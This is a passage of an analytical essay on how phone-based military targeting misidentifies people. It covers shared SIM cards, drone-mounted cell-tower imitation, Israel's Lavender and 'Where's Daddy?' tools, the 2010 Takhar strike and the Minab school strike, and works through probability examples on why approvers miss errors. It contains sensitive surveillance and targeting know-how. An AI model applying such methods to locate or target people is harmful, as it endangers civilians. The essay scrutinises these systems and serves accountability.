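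The men's answers may be even more relevant to targeting, because most suspected militants are men. Seventeen per cent of male users said that they could not go online more because the phone they used was shared. Only 4 per cent had no internet-enabled phone of their own, so at least 13 per cent had one and still used a shared phone. With perhaps 300 male users in the sample, the 17 per cent could easily be off by four percentage points, but the survey clearly shows that some phones have more than one user.

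The GSMA's definition of an owner also allows for sharing. *Methodology The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025) defines an owner as someone who has "sole or main use" of a SIM card, or of a phone that does not need one, and uses it at least once a month. A man whose brother borrows his phone every evening is therefore still its owner. One user can also have several connections, so the same methodology estimates the number of smartphone users by dividing the number of smartphone connections by the average number of SIM cards per user. If the average were 1.5, 55 million SIM cards would belong to fewer than 37 million people.

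This is only indirect evidence about strikes. The sharing figures concern internet use, not calls, and they do not show how often people sell handsets or pass on SIM cards. The survey took place more than a decade after the SKYNET experiment and did not cover Afghanistan or Gaza. Militants may also share phones less than other people do, to protect secrets, or more, because they know someone may be tracking them.

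The evidence for Gaza is cruder. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) gives a pre-war total of active mobile subscriptions that works out at about 45 for every 100 residents, children included. Some people must have had more than one, so many others had none and presumably borrowed a phone when they needed to call. One of the officers who spoke to Abraham said that during the war people lost contact with their families and gave their phone "to a friend or a wife" or lost it.

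The same officer said that an "automatic mechanism" determined which number belonged to whom, and that nobody could rely on it completely. This suggests that software linked at least some phones to people, in addition to rating the people. Attribution errors entered the process in two places. Lavender flagged some people because they used a device that had once belonged to a militant, so the old user's history affected the new user's rating. In the cases B. described, the army had the right person on its list but followed a phone that the person no longer had.

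The officers checked that the target was a man, apparently by listening to a voice. If a militant's wife answered her husband's old phone, she would fail this check and the officer might conclude that something was wrong, but a brother or grown son would pass. That could be why B. mentioned only male recipients when he listed the usual mistakes, though it may be because men received most of the phones.

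### Locating the phone

Armed forces can locate a phone much more precisely than they can identify the person holding it. The least precise methods of locating a phone rely on cell towers. Human Rights Watch considers triangulation from towers unlikely to show exactly where a device is, and notes that power cuts and network damage made it even less accurate in Gaza. It also doubts that a phone's GPS data is accurate enough on its own for a precision attack.

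JSOC used a more precise system, code-named GILGAMESH, a drone-mounted device that imitates a cell tower. It calculates the phone's distance from the strength of its signal, which places the phone somewhere on a ring around the drone. As the drone moves, new measurements produce more rings, and the phone should be where they cross. Walls and hills also weaken the signal, so the distances are inexact and the software has to combine many measurements.

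The Intercept says the military could track a phone in this way to within 30 feet, or about nine metres. A circle with that radius covers roughly 260 square metres, which is larger than most houses, and takes in every floor of a building. The system can therefore pick out a farmhouse, or one car on an empty road, but it cannot show which of six people in a room is carrying the phone. "This isn't a science. This is an art," instructors told the crews they trained on GILGAMESH.

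The device can search for either a SIM card or a handset, and the choice affects who could be mistaken for the target. A search for Adam's SIM card would lead to within nine metres of Clara, while a search for his handset would lead to within nine metres of Basil.

According to The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary*, US forces used "touchdown" to mean that a raid or strike had neutralised the target's phone, and "jackpot" to mean that it had killed the intended person. In these terms, an attribution error is a touchdown without a jackpot. The glossary says that most drone strikes were aimed at phones.

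A phone that is switched off cannot be located in this way, and much of Yemen had no mobile network. Schneier explains that the NSA also traced people through the internet. It found Hassan Guhl, whom a drone later killed, after he read an email from his wife in an internet café. An email account requires a password and does not pass to a stranger with a second-hand phone, so it may be a better guide to identity than a SIM card. But families also share accounts, and anyone who borrows a phone that is still logged in can open the owner's account.

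### "Where's Daddy?"

The Israeli army wanted to know when people marked by Lavender were at home. Abraham's sources said that its surveillance systems could easily link residents of Gaza to their family houses, and that several programs then tracked thousands of people at once. One program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a person on its list entered the family house, and the officer marked the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military was using a tool that worked this way, using phone locations, but could not confirm other technical details.

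The program's alerts don't show whether the target still has the phone. If a militant has given his phone to a son who lives with him, it will go out in the morning and come home at night just as before. An officer might take its arrival as confirmation that the militant was home, but the program would send the same alert for the son. In attacks on homes, officers were therefore particularly likely to mistake one family member for another. These mistakes were also more deadly, because the rest of the family was likely to be in the house.

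If a phone has passed to a stranger, it will usually be at a different address at night, which should reveal the mistake. But B. said the army would bomb even a "random man" in his own house. If he meant this literally, the army must sometimes have worked out the address from the phone rather than from an independent record of where the militant lived. An analyst might have questioned a sudden move in peacetime, but after the evacuation orders of October 2023, a change of address was to be expected.

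So many people were under surveillance that there was little time to check who was using each phone. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system in one day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. At five minutes per person, these checks would have taken 100 hours.

Even a target who had the phone and had gone home might leave before the bomb fell. Abraham's article, republished in full by TRANSCEND, contains several accounts of this. In one, officers understood that a target was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved to another house with his family, but two other families with children were in the building that was bombed. The officer who described the strike said it was a reason he agreed to be interviewed.

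Another officer said that he had "many times" attacked a house when the target was not there, and three sources said they had witnessed such a case. One source said that officers sometimes checked the location again and at other times reasoned that the target had been there "in the last few hours", so they could bomb. The tracking programs worked in real time, so a second check would not necessarily have required new technology. It would have shown that a target had left only if he had taken his phone with him.

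The military told +972 that it examined each target individually and assessed the expected military advantage and civilian harm each time. It did not say how long before a strike officers had to confirm that the target was present. The officers' accounts establish that the error happened repeatedly, but not what share of strikes it affected, because none of them gave a figure for how often targets had left.

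### Other people's phones

A target who stops using phones may still be traceable through the people around him. The New York Times' *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*, published in August 2025, describes how Israel did this during its war with Iran that June. On 16 June, Iran's Supreme National Security Council met in a bunker 100 feet below a mountainside in Tehran. President Masoud Pezeshkian and the other officials arrived in separate cars, without mobile phones. Israel found the meeting by hacking the phones of bodyguards who had come with them and were waiting outside.

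The phones had led Israel to the right meeting. Israeli jets dropped six bombs on the bunker's entrances and exits, killing a few of the guards waiting outside but nobody inside.

Tracking an official through a guard's phone requires an extra inference. The attacker must know who uses the phone, whom that person protects, and whether the two are together at the moment. A guard who works 12 hours a day is away from the official for the other 12, and may be reassigned without anyone outside the unit knowing, so one guard's phone is a poor guide by itself. But if the phones of guards who protect several different ministers arrive at the same mountainside within half an hour, the ministers are very likely meeting there. SKYNET's analysts similarly searched for phones that travelled together, but they did so to identify a courier's associates, whereas Israel apparently already knew who the guards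 were and used their phones to find the officials.

The New York Times interviewed nine Israeli military and intelligence officials, five senior Iranian officials and two members of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The agreement between the two sides makes the account of the phones more credible, although both had reasons to prefer it. Iranian officials might rather blame careless guards than admit that a colleague was a spy, and Israeli officials would have reason to credit the phones if they had a spy to protect. Iran did arrest dozens of people on suspicion of spying for Israel. The article presents phones as central to finding many of the commanders and scientists whom Israel killed that week, but not as Israel's only source of information.

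Iran's precautions helped to create the weakness. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had ordered large contingents of bodyguards and warned officials against using mobile phones, but at first the ban did not cover the guards, some of whom posted on social media. An Israeli defence official told the newspaper that the use of so many guards was "a weakness that we imposed on them". After the first day of killings, Iran allowed guards travelling with officials to carry only walkie-talkies, but somebody broke the rule and took a phone to the meeting.

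The bodyguards belonged to a unit of the Revolutionary Guard, which is part of Iran's armed forces, so an attacker could argue that they were lawful targets themselves. The same method can expose people who are not lawful targets. Sasan Karimi, a former Iranian official, told The New York Times that Israel had traced most of the commanders through the phones of guards, drivers and people they spoke to. If a militant in Gaza or Yemen never carries a phone, the agency may instead track the phone of a civilian driver or a teenage son. It could correctly identify that phone's owner and still kill the owner on an evening when the militant was elsewhere.

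Before the strike that killed Khamenei at the start of a later war, Israel and the US reportedly had other ways to check his location. According to The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras, and the CIA had learned that he planned to be at his compound on a Saturday morning. The two countries delayed their first strikes by several hours because of that information. Few governments would work this hard to confirm the location of a junior militant.

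## The Takhar strike: two men and one SIM card

US forces in Afghanistan spent nearly six months tracking a provincial Taliban official, and on 2 September 2010 they bombed the user of a phone they believed was his. The man they killed was almost certainly someone else. *The Takhar attack* (2011), by Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group, reconstructs the case from interviews with survivors, witnesses, police and senior Afghan officials. Senior officers from the special forces unit behind the strike also talked to Clark, so part of the unit's reasoning is public.

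### The attack on the convoy

That morning six vehicles were driving through Rustaq district in Takhar, a northern province. The passengers included Abdul Wahid Khorasani, a candidate in the coming parliamentary election, and his uncle and election agent, Zabet Amanullah. KPBS (2011) reports that an F-16 fighter dropped two bombs and that a helicopter gunship followed. In the television documentary *Kill/Capture* (Grey and Edge, 2011), Ihsanullah, a schoolteacher in the last vehicle, said that two explosions destroyed one of the cars and that helicopters then fired at the survivors.

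ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, announced a precision strike on a senior member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan (IMU), a militant group allied with the Taliban. ISAF believed he was deputy shadow governor of Takhar, a post in the Taliban's rival administration. *Reconstructie aanval in Takhar met burgerdoden van 2 September 2010* (2011), a Dutch blog post, reproduces the announcement. ISAF said the strike had killed or injured "eight to 12 insurgents" and that several passengers had carried weapons.

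The provincial governor, Abdul Jabar Taqwa, protested that the Americans had attacked civilians in a campaign convoy. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, was in Kabul that day. He promised to look into the reports of civilian deaths but maintained that the target had organised attacks in Kabul and the north. After a review, the military called the strike "selective, surgical and legitimate", though it could not rule out civilian casualties.

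Accounts of the death toll differ. Clark counts ten civilians dead, Amanullah and nine fellow campaigners. The New York Times initially reported 12, according to CJR's *What Really Happened in Takhar?* (2010), and Frontline's *A "Kill/Capture" Mission Challenged* (2011) gives eight. ISAF's figure combines the dead and the injured. Clark's number deserves the most weight because she and her colleagues compiled a short biography of everyone in the convoy, including those who escaped unharmed.

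### How analysts turned two men into one

The officers told Clark that their search began with a detainee in US custody, whose information led them to a relative, Muhammad Amin. They identified Amin as the shadow deputy governor, and Clark agrees that he held the post. Analysts then monitored mobile phones to map the Taliban and IMU contacts around him, much as SKYNET's analysts worked outwards from a known suspect. One of the numbers Amin had been calling was in Kabul.

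emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011), a blog post, quotes Clark's report on the next step. The analysts "came to believe" that Amin had acquired the SIM card for that Kabul number, had started using it himself and was now calling himself Zabet Amanullah. According to Clark, the number simply belonged to Amanullah, a real person whom Amin knew.

Nobody outside the military seems to know why the analysts thought the card had changed hands. Clark told Grey and Edge that she didn't know whether the analysts had mixed up names or phone numbers. *The Takhar Case* (Clark 2014) describes the error as a mix-up of SIM numbers, which doesn't explain how it happened. The names may have contributed, since the CJR article, published the day after the strike, speculated that "Amanullah" could easily become "Amin" if intelligence staff took one for a nickname.

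In Gaza, according to the Israeli officer B., the army often failed to realise that a phone had changed hands. In the Takhar case, analysts made the opposite mistake and inferred a handover that had not happened. They had some reason to suspect one, since Taliban leaders did exchange SIM cards to confuse the people tracking them. But if Amin had taken over the card, someone else must have been using it earlier, when he rang the number. The analysts needed to find out who that was and where that person had gone. Clark says they failed to make even the most basic background checks.

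### The evidence for two men

Daily Kos' *A Targeted Killing* summarises Amanullah's biography from Clark's report. He fought the Soviets, spent three years as the prisoner of a rival Afghan faction, escaped and joined the Taliban. After the US invasion in 2001, he handed in his weapons and moved to Peshawar, in Pakistan, where he documented war crimes for the Afghanistan Justice Project. Pakistan's intelligence service later arrested and tortured him, and he settled in Kabul after his release.

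The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'* reports that he studied English and computing there and had a stake in a pharmacy. He lived openly, appearing in the local media and giving a campaign speech on 25 August 2010, eight days before the strike.

Amanullah's past did give analysts some grounds for interest. The governor of Takhar told NPR's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* that Amanullah was not an insurgent but had kept in contact with some current Taliban fighters. The chief of Rustaq district said that Amanullah had recently returned from a long trip to Pakistan. ISAF had similarly described its target as having travelled from Pakistan to Takhar that spring.

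The evidence most damaging to the military was that Amin was alive in Pakistan six months after the strike. Michael Semple, a former UN official and Taliban expert, met him there in March 2011. In an article quoted by Daily Kos, Semple says that Amin carried an identity card, had served as deputy governor and described family relationships that the special forces also had in their notes. Clark compared what the unit had told her about Amin with what he said about himself and with two other independent sources, according to a passage in Foust (2011), in *Pretty Unreal*.

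Amin also said that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone about two days before the strike. In that call, he said, Amanullah told him he was supporting Khorasani because he was determined to keep Qazi Kabir, a local strongman, out of parliament. This account depends on the word of an insurgent commander who had reason to embarrass NATO, but it is plausible because Amanullah had once been Kabir's lieutenant and had fallen out with him. A US agency could have checked such a claim against call records.

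Semple had worked with Amanullah at the Afghanistan Justice Project, and Clark had met him in 2008, so both may have been inclined to believe he was innocent. But that doesn't explain how a man in Pakistan came to have Amin's identity card, career and relatives.

If Amin survived, NATO killed the wrong man. Amanullah could still have helped the insurgents, and it is harder to prove that he never did. Clark thought it "implausible" that someone who lived so openly in Kabul could also be a battlefield commander, and nobody has published evidence that Amanullah was one.

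### NATO's reply

NATO said that the man it had killed was Amin, not that it had killed Amanullah for being in touch with the Taliban. John Dorrian, a NATO spokesman, told NPR that "multiple sources of intelligence" confirmed the target and that the coalition had tracked him for nearly six months. When Grey asked General David Petraeus, who commanded the international forces, what had made him think this was the right man, Petraeus replied, "we didn't think in this case, with respect, we knew". He cited days of surveillance by "the unblinking eye", along with other forms of intelligence.

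The military said that its proof was conclusive but that publishing it would jeopardise its methods, so outsiders cannot rule out that some of the evidence was good. Most of what officials did describe is ambiguous. According to the New York Times' *Murky Identities and Ties Hinder NATO’s Hunt for Afghan Insurgents, Report Says* (2011), Dorrian said that the evidence included confirmation from a family member. This would strongly support NATO's case if a relative of Amin's had recognised his voice in a recording from the tracked phone, but it would add nothing if the relative had only confirmed that Amin was the deputy governor, because Clark accepts that he was.

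A US official also told Grey and Edge, "We know that this man was ordering attacks," but did not say which phone the orders came from. Orders given on the SIM card that Amanullah carried would be powerful evidence against him, but orders given on another of Amin's phones would show only that Amin was a commander.

The same official said insurgents themselves were saying after the strike that the US had killed its target. They may have got this from the news. The Long War Journal, a website that follows militant groups, had named Amin as the target by the next day. Amin said he saw his name in the media, realised the attack had been meant for him and didn't discuss it with anyone. Some of his comrades may well have thought he was dead.

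The New York Times gave a third version, in which a Taliban leader whom Amanullah knew had been using Amanullah's name as an alias. The newspaper attributed this to Clark's report, but Clark says the analysts mistakenly believed the leader used this alias. Even if the newspaper was right, the man in the convoy was Amanullah, not the Taliban leader.

*Kill or Capture 3* (Clark, 2011) suggests that Petraeus's public support for the intelligence may have made it harder for the military to back down. The strike also led to a case in London, where Habib Rahman, who had lost five relatives in it, asked a court to review Britain's alleged role in compiling the list of targets. A judge dismissed the claim in November 2013 without having to decide who had been in the car, finding no sound evidence that the British policing agency Rahman accused had helped draw up the list.

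### What months of tracking added

When Clark pressed the officers about the existence of a real Zabet Amanullah, they replied that they had been "targeting the telephones", not tracking a name. This was a fair account of how they found him, since they had followed a real SIM card to the right place and the man who regularly used it was there. But they wrongly attached Amin's history to that man. The name mattered because they were tracking the phone only in the belief that it would lead them to Amin.

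Once the analysts had made the false link, they could interpret almost anything Amanullah did as something Amin had done. When he gave his own name on the phone, they took it for an alias. When he went north to campaign, Clark told NPR, they thought he was the shadow governor. The military then assumed that everyone travelling with him was one of his fighters. Even a call between Amanullah and the real Amin could have looked like the deputy governor talking to an associate. These interpretations are fairly reasonable for someone who already accepts the link, which is why the error was so hard to notice from the file alone.

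An observation tests a link only if it is more or less likely when the link is true than when it is false. Suppose that analysts are 90 per cent sure a phone's user is Amin, and the phone then travels to Takhar during an election campaign. They think this journey is 80 per cent likely whether the user is a Taliban official from Takhar or a local politician. They should still be 90 per cent sure after the journey, and after 50 other observations of the same kind. But if they ask each time only whether the observation fits Amin, they will answer yes 50 times and probably become much more confident.

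Now suppose they hear the user talking to someone who is on another phone they know to be Amin's. They put the chance of this at 1 per cent if the user is Amin, who might have lent the other phone to a friend, and at 50 per cent if the user is an acquaintance of his. The odds that the user is Amin, which were nine to one in favour, should fall by a factor of 50. This one call lowers the probability from 90 to about 15 per cent, and is stronger evidence of who the user is than months of tracking the phone.

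Aerial surveillance has a similar limitation, because analysts can watch a man for days without learning his name. If they already believe he is Amin, watching him may still make them more confident that he is.

A US general identified a similar problem in a 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed a man named Ahmadi and members of his family after eight hours of surveillance. The Intercept (2021) reports that the official review blamed "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns", and that its author, Lieutenant General Sami Said, suggested the signs against Ahmadi had included picking up a laptop bag and driving a Toyota Corolla, a common car in Afghanistan. The military had months to correct its mistake in Takhar, but extra time helps only if analysts spend some of it looking for evidence that they are wrong.

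### Facts that would have broken the link

Several facts could have shown the analysts that they were dealing with two men:

| Fact | Why it matters | Was it available before the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| A real Zabet Amanullah was campaigning in Takhar | The name need not be an alias | Yes, from election coverage or local officials |
| The Kabul number had the same user before and after the supposed handover | Amin had not acquired the SIM card | Possibly, from earlier recordings or people who knew the user |
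| Amanullah was in India when the target was supposedly running operations in northern Afghanistan | One man could not be in both places | Probably, from travel records, if analysts had looked him up |
| Amanullah and Amin spoke by phone about two days before the strike | There were two people on the line | Possibly, if analysts had recorded the call or recognised Amin's number |
| Amin was alive in Pakistan after the strike | The dead man was not Amin | No, although finding him earlier would also have exposed the error |

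The Independent reports that stamps in Amanullah's passport confirmed his trip to India, where he was receiving medical treatment. The stamps would have been excellent evidence, but the analysts had no reason to look for his passport while they thought his name was only an alias. The second fact is more relevant to what they had to decide. Their theory required the number to have changed users, so comparing voices from before and after the supposed change would have tested it directly. It is unclear whether they had any earlier recordings.

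The easiest check was to find out whether Zabet Amanullah existed. Clark told NPR that any local official in Takhar could have confirmed that Amanullah and Amin were different people. The military might reasonably have worried that an official would warn the target, especially in a province where the Taliban had a shadow administration. But analysts could have watched the election coverage without alerting anyone. If they had found Amanullah in it, they could have looked into his past and travel before deciding whether to risk asking an official.

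Surveillance of the convoy might also have raised doubts. Armed passengers were weak evidence that it belonged to insurgents. The CJR article pointed out that rival armed groups had fought in the area for years and that campaigners might well want protection. According to Grey and Edge, the campaigners had a police escort for part of their journey because they feared a Taliban attack. If the analysts were watching then, they should have wondered why police would protect the Taliban's deputy governor.

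## Why the approver cannot see the error

Whoever approved the Takhar strike had months of reporting on the phone to go on, and much of it was probably accurate about where the phone went and whom it called. The name on the file was wrong. An approver may read such a file carefully and find no fault in it, for four reasons:

1. The nomination shows a name and perhaps a score, but not when or how someone tied the phone to that name.
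2. The supporting reports follow the same phone, so they agree with one another even if the wrong person has it.
3. What a camera shows, such as a man entering a house, fits the target and also fits whoever has the phone now.
4. The checks that officers make before a strike test something else.

If all four statements are true, the file looks the same whether or not the right person has the phone, so the approver cannot tell the two cases apart. This argument applies only to attribution errors. A file may well expose a classification error, for instance if the approver notices that the wool trader always calls the commander on the day he pays his road tolls. The four statements are claims about how armies work in practice, so any of them could be false of a particular army.

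### A name without a history

The Israeli officers' account supports the first statement most directly, since they said they did not have to look at the intelligence behind Lavender's choices. Abraham's sources also said the army knew that its minimal supervision would not discover mistakes about who was using which phone. Similarly, the SKYNET slides in The Intercept include a table of travellers between Peshawar and Lahore that has columns for each phone's route, number, SIM identity and contacts, but none for who was using it or how anybody knew. However, that table was a worksheet for analysts rather than a nomination.

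Without the date on which an analyst confirmed a phone's user, an approver cannot judge how likely it is that the phone has since changed hands. If 2 per cent of phones change hands each month, the chance is 2 per cent for a phone whose user was confirmed a month ago and 38 per cent for one whose user was confirmed two years ago. An approver who sees only two names with the same score has no reason to treat them differently.

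Approvers can reasonably rely on the analysts' work without redoing it, as a surgeon relies on a laboratory's blood test, if the analysts pass on how sure they are. Sometimes they do, as when an NSA slide labelled a phone "PROB AHMED ZAIDAN". But an approver cannot tell from "probably" whether the doubt is about a spelling or about a phone that three brothers share.

Current software could in principle show much more. The US military's main targeting platform is Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes what its users see. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command combined 179 data sources on one map. Image-recognition models search drone and satellite pictures for possible targets and put a yellow box around each. A user can select a target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to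 strike, order the attack and watch the result.

People can check those boxes by looking at them. If the software has labelled a bus as a missile launcher, the bus is visible in the picture. A dot on a map that marks a phone does not show who is using it, and the evidence about the user is somewhere else. CSIS includes signals intelligence among the material that such a platform may need to combine, but its account is mostly about vehicles, buildings and weapons, and does not cover whether or how the software shows why a phone is linked to a person.

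Combining the sources might expose some mistakes. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. With more time, and with travel records on the same screen as a phone's movements, an analyst might notice that one man seems to be in two countries at once. That would be an improvement on the Takhar case, but it depends on somebody having entered the right travel records under a name that brings them up.

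People further along the chain probably see less. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes trials in which a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet and passed it on. In May 2026, a Palantir representative gave another example, in which the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire control computer and the pilot need only release the missile. That message presumably contains a position but not the history of a SIM card, so the pilot has little way to notice that the card has a new owner.

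Evidence from a strike on a building, rather than on a phone, suggests that some US software does warn its users that information is old. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, US missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The *Letter to SecDef on Minab strikes* from Senator Kaine's office puts the number of civilians killed at over 150, most of them children. The building had once been part of the military base next door, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One (2026). US intelligence still treated the school as part of the base, an outdated link like the one between a phone and its previous user.

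The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN, says that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings. A CNN report carried by KEYT attributes the decision to senior commanders, who were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. If these accounts are right, the first statement is false of that platform, at least for outdated information, because the approvers could see that something might be wrong and went ahead.

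An alert of this kind would be less useful for phones, because a building usually changes its use over months or years, while a phone can change hands in an afternoon. An alert that appears when a record is a year old would miss a phone sold last week. Some of what the military knew about the school also didn't reach the people who needed it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019. The note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected.

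### Several reports about one phone

An approver will usually feel safer with three reports than with one. How much safer depends on whether the reports could be wrong for the same reason. Take Hasan, the invented militant whose brother may now have his phone. A report should change the approver's view of who has it as follows:

Odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of such a report if Hasan has the phone ÷ chance of it if someone else does)

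Suppose the odds that Hasan has the phone are even at first, and each of three reports is five times as likely if he has it as if he doesn't. An informant might have seen him use it last week, his mother might have addressed him by name in a call, and a shopkeeper might have just sold him credit for that number. If these reports are independent, the odds become 5 × 5 × 5, or 125 to one, a probability of about 99 per cent.

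Now suppose that the reports describe a call to a commander, a night near a weapons store and a meeting with two fighters. All three have Hasan's name at the top because an analyst once entered the number under his name and everyone since has copied that entry. The entry favours Hasan five to one. Once the approver has counted it, the reports add no evidence about who has the phone, because they would carry Hasan's name even if the entry were wrong. Their likelihood ratio is one, so the odds stay at five to one, a probability of 83 per cent.

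Reports may also partly overlap. In the middle row below, the second and third reports each favour Hasan two to one after the approver allows for what they share with the first.

| Three reports | Odds that Hasan has the phone | Probability | Wrong person, per 1,000 such files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 125 to 1 | 99% | 8 |
| Partly overlapping | 20 to 1 | 95% | 48 |
| All repeating one link | 5 to 1 | 83% | 167 |

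An approver who mistakes the bottom row for the top one will expect 8 errors in 1,000 files when there are 167. A hundred more reports of the same kind might make it practically certain that the phone's user was a militant when the reports were written, but the chance that Hasan has the phone today would still be 83 per cent. The file becomes more persuasive as these reports accumulate, and the approver can easily overlook that they add no evidence about who has the phone now.

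Reports on one phone can disagree after it changes hands. If Hasan sells his phone to a baker, the night-time meetings stop and the phone starts going to a bakery at four in the morning. Someone who reads the latest reports first could well spot this. But the old reports stay in the file, and a month after the sale, a score based on the last six months of calls would still rest mainly on Hasan's. The change will be even harder to notice if the new user is Hasan's brother.

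Agencies combine phone records with other sources, which can produce independent evidence but can also join evidence about two different people through a single weak link. The IDF, for example, describes the purpose of its database as cross-referencing intelligence sources. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, illustrates the risk in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story written as a warning. Someone carries a phone into a building under surveillance and sends a text that a machine translates as "launching soon". Software finds that the phone's SIM card is registered to Christo, a 30-year-old whose risk score of seven out of ten is just enough to count him as a member of the enemy's army. The analyst has three minutes to review his social media posts, his contacts and camera sightings of him near a military base.

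Suppose Christo had bought the SIM card for a cousin. The posts and sightings would be good evidence about Christo, and they come from outside the phone, but they wouldn't show that he sent the text. Only the registration entry would connect him to the text, and the analyst could spend all three minutes on the posts without testing that entry.

SKYNET's "human in the loop" does not remove this difficulty. The analyst's questions on that slide, such as whether a travelling companion's phone has made any calls, are about phones. Another slide includes a more useful instruction to look for "handset sharing behavior", which might reveal a second user, but not if the handset and SIM card had moved together. The approver could learn of the error only if a reviewer obtained evidence about the phone's present user that did not depend on the original link, and passed on any doubts. The slides do not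 show whether the NSA's analysts could do either.

### A man in a house

Drone crews watch people as well as phones, but whether long surveillance reveals that the wrong person has a phone depends on what the crew can compare the picture with. A drone may show a man coming home each evening as the phone arrives, but it would show the same thing if the brother who shares Hasan's house had the phone. As with the campaign journey in Takhar, an approver who was 83 per cent sure that Hasan has the phone should be exactly as sure after seeing this.

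In the Airwars story, software classifies the people loading crates into trucks as "military-aged males" based on their size and gait. That would exclude small children and some women, but it would not distinguish Hasan from his brother or from most other men in town.

But suppose Hasan has an old injury that gives him a visible limp nine times out of ten when he walks. The man on the screen walks normally. This is ten times as likely if he is somebody else, so the odds that he is Hasan drop from five to one in favour to two to one against, and the probability drops from 83 to 33 per cent. Surveillance could also show the man opening a bakery every morning, or living at an address where Hasan's family has never lived.

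Long surveillance would reveal the mistaken identity if the crew knew something visible about the target, had learned it other than by watching the phone's user, and checked for it. The independent source matters because a crew that has followed the wrong man for a month will find that he matches all their pictures of "Hasan", since they are pictures of him.

These conditions are more likely to be met for a senior commander, since an agency may have photographs and descriptions of him, than for the junior fighters Israel had not routinely tracked. Israel also could not have gathered days of drone footage on each of the 37,000 people Lavender marked. Surveillance may have exposed more wrong identifications than the public knows about, because an army that cancels a strike has little reason to announce it.

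### The 20-second check

B. described the clearest example of a check that tests something else. For each person Lavender marked as a junior militant, he spent about 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man by checking for a male voice. B., who did dozens of these checks a day, told Abraham that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

That is slightly too harsh. The army assumed that the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women in them, so a woman's voice meant that the machine had probably made a mistake. The check could catch some attribution errors. To see how many, take 1,000 nominated men and suppose that 10 per cent of their phones are with the wrong person, and that 70 per cent of those people are men:

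| | Before the check | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person has the phone | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Another man has it | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| A woman has it | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Share with the wrong person | 10% | | 7% |

After the check, 70 of the 970 approved targets, or about 7 per cent, are still wrong. The 10 per cent error rate is illustrative and matches the rate in the army's own sample, which may not have measured this kind of error. The 70 per cent share of men among the wrong users is invented. If the share were half, about 5 per cent of the approved targets would be wrong, and if it were 90 per cent, about 9 per cent would be. The true figure may be closer to 9 per cent, since the recipients B. mentioned were all male.

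Listeners are only 1.4 times as likely to hear a male voice when the target is the right person as when he is the wrong one. To reduce the errors from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, a check would need a result that is 11 times as likely with the right person as with the wrong one.

Even the 7 per cent figure assumes that the officer heard whoever had the phone at the time of the check. The officers' account does not make clear whether they listened to live calls or recordings. If an officer played a recording from before Hasan gave his phone away, the voice would be Hasan's. The phone would pass the check no matter who had it by then, and the error rate would stay at 10 per cent.

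Officers made other checks, and one of those might catch a wrong identification by accident. B. said permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage. An officer who looks up a house's residents to estimate how many civilians will die might notice that the target's family lives elsewhere. This could have been a valuable safeguard in a slower campaign, but B. said that in the first week "you didn't really count people", because officers could not tell whether the residents were at home.

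Adding more checks does not necessarily help. Five checks that each catch half of the remaining errors let only about 3 per cent through, but if all five consult the same database entry, the first may catch half and the other four none. Something like this seems to have happened with the school in Minab. According to Senator Kaine's letter, the military continued to revalidate the building as a target despite the analyst's doubts. Each revalidation may have looked like fresh confirmation to the next person who opened the file.

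### What an independent examination would have to be

The Israeli military denies that any of this describes its procedure. In a statement to the Guardian that differs greatly from B.'s account, the IDF says its directives require analysts to "conduct independent examinations" and verify that targets "meet the relevant definitions" in international law and in its own rules.

Outsiders can't settle which account is right in every case, because, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out, nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. RUSI is a British defence research institute. But even if analysts followed the directive exactly, the examination it describes might not find an attribution error, because the definitions concern who is a lawful target. An analyst could establish beyond doubt that Hasan belongs to Hamas's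 military wing, and the bomb could still kill his brother because of an attribution error.

A second analyst who has never met the first may still lack independent evidence. The second analyst may catch a misreading or a careless inference, but if both rely on the entry that ties the number to Hasan, they will probably make the same mistake. The approver needs evidence that could have turned out differently if someone else had the phone. If the probability that Hasan has the phone starts at 83 per cent, one recent voice comparison that favoured him by 20 to one would raise it to 99 per cent, the figure the approver had wrongly hoped to reach with three copies of the same link.

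The IDF's reply would therefore defeat the argument if, shortly before each strike, analysts established who currently had the phone, using evidence that did not rest on the old link between phone and person. The IDF does not say that they do this. It does mention individual assessments of military advantage and civilian harm, but these start from the assumption that the target is the person on the file.

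### Trusting the machine and trusting the file

Automation bias, or excessive trust in what a machine produces, seems to be only part of the explanation. Human Rights Watch attributes the bias partly to a perception that digital tools are more neutral than people, and says studies have found that users may keep relying on a tool even when other information contradicts it. B.'s account suggests something similar. He said officers at first checked that the machine "didn't get confused", but stopped after finding that it was right most of the time.

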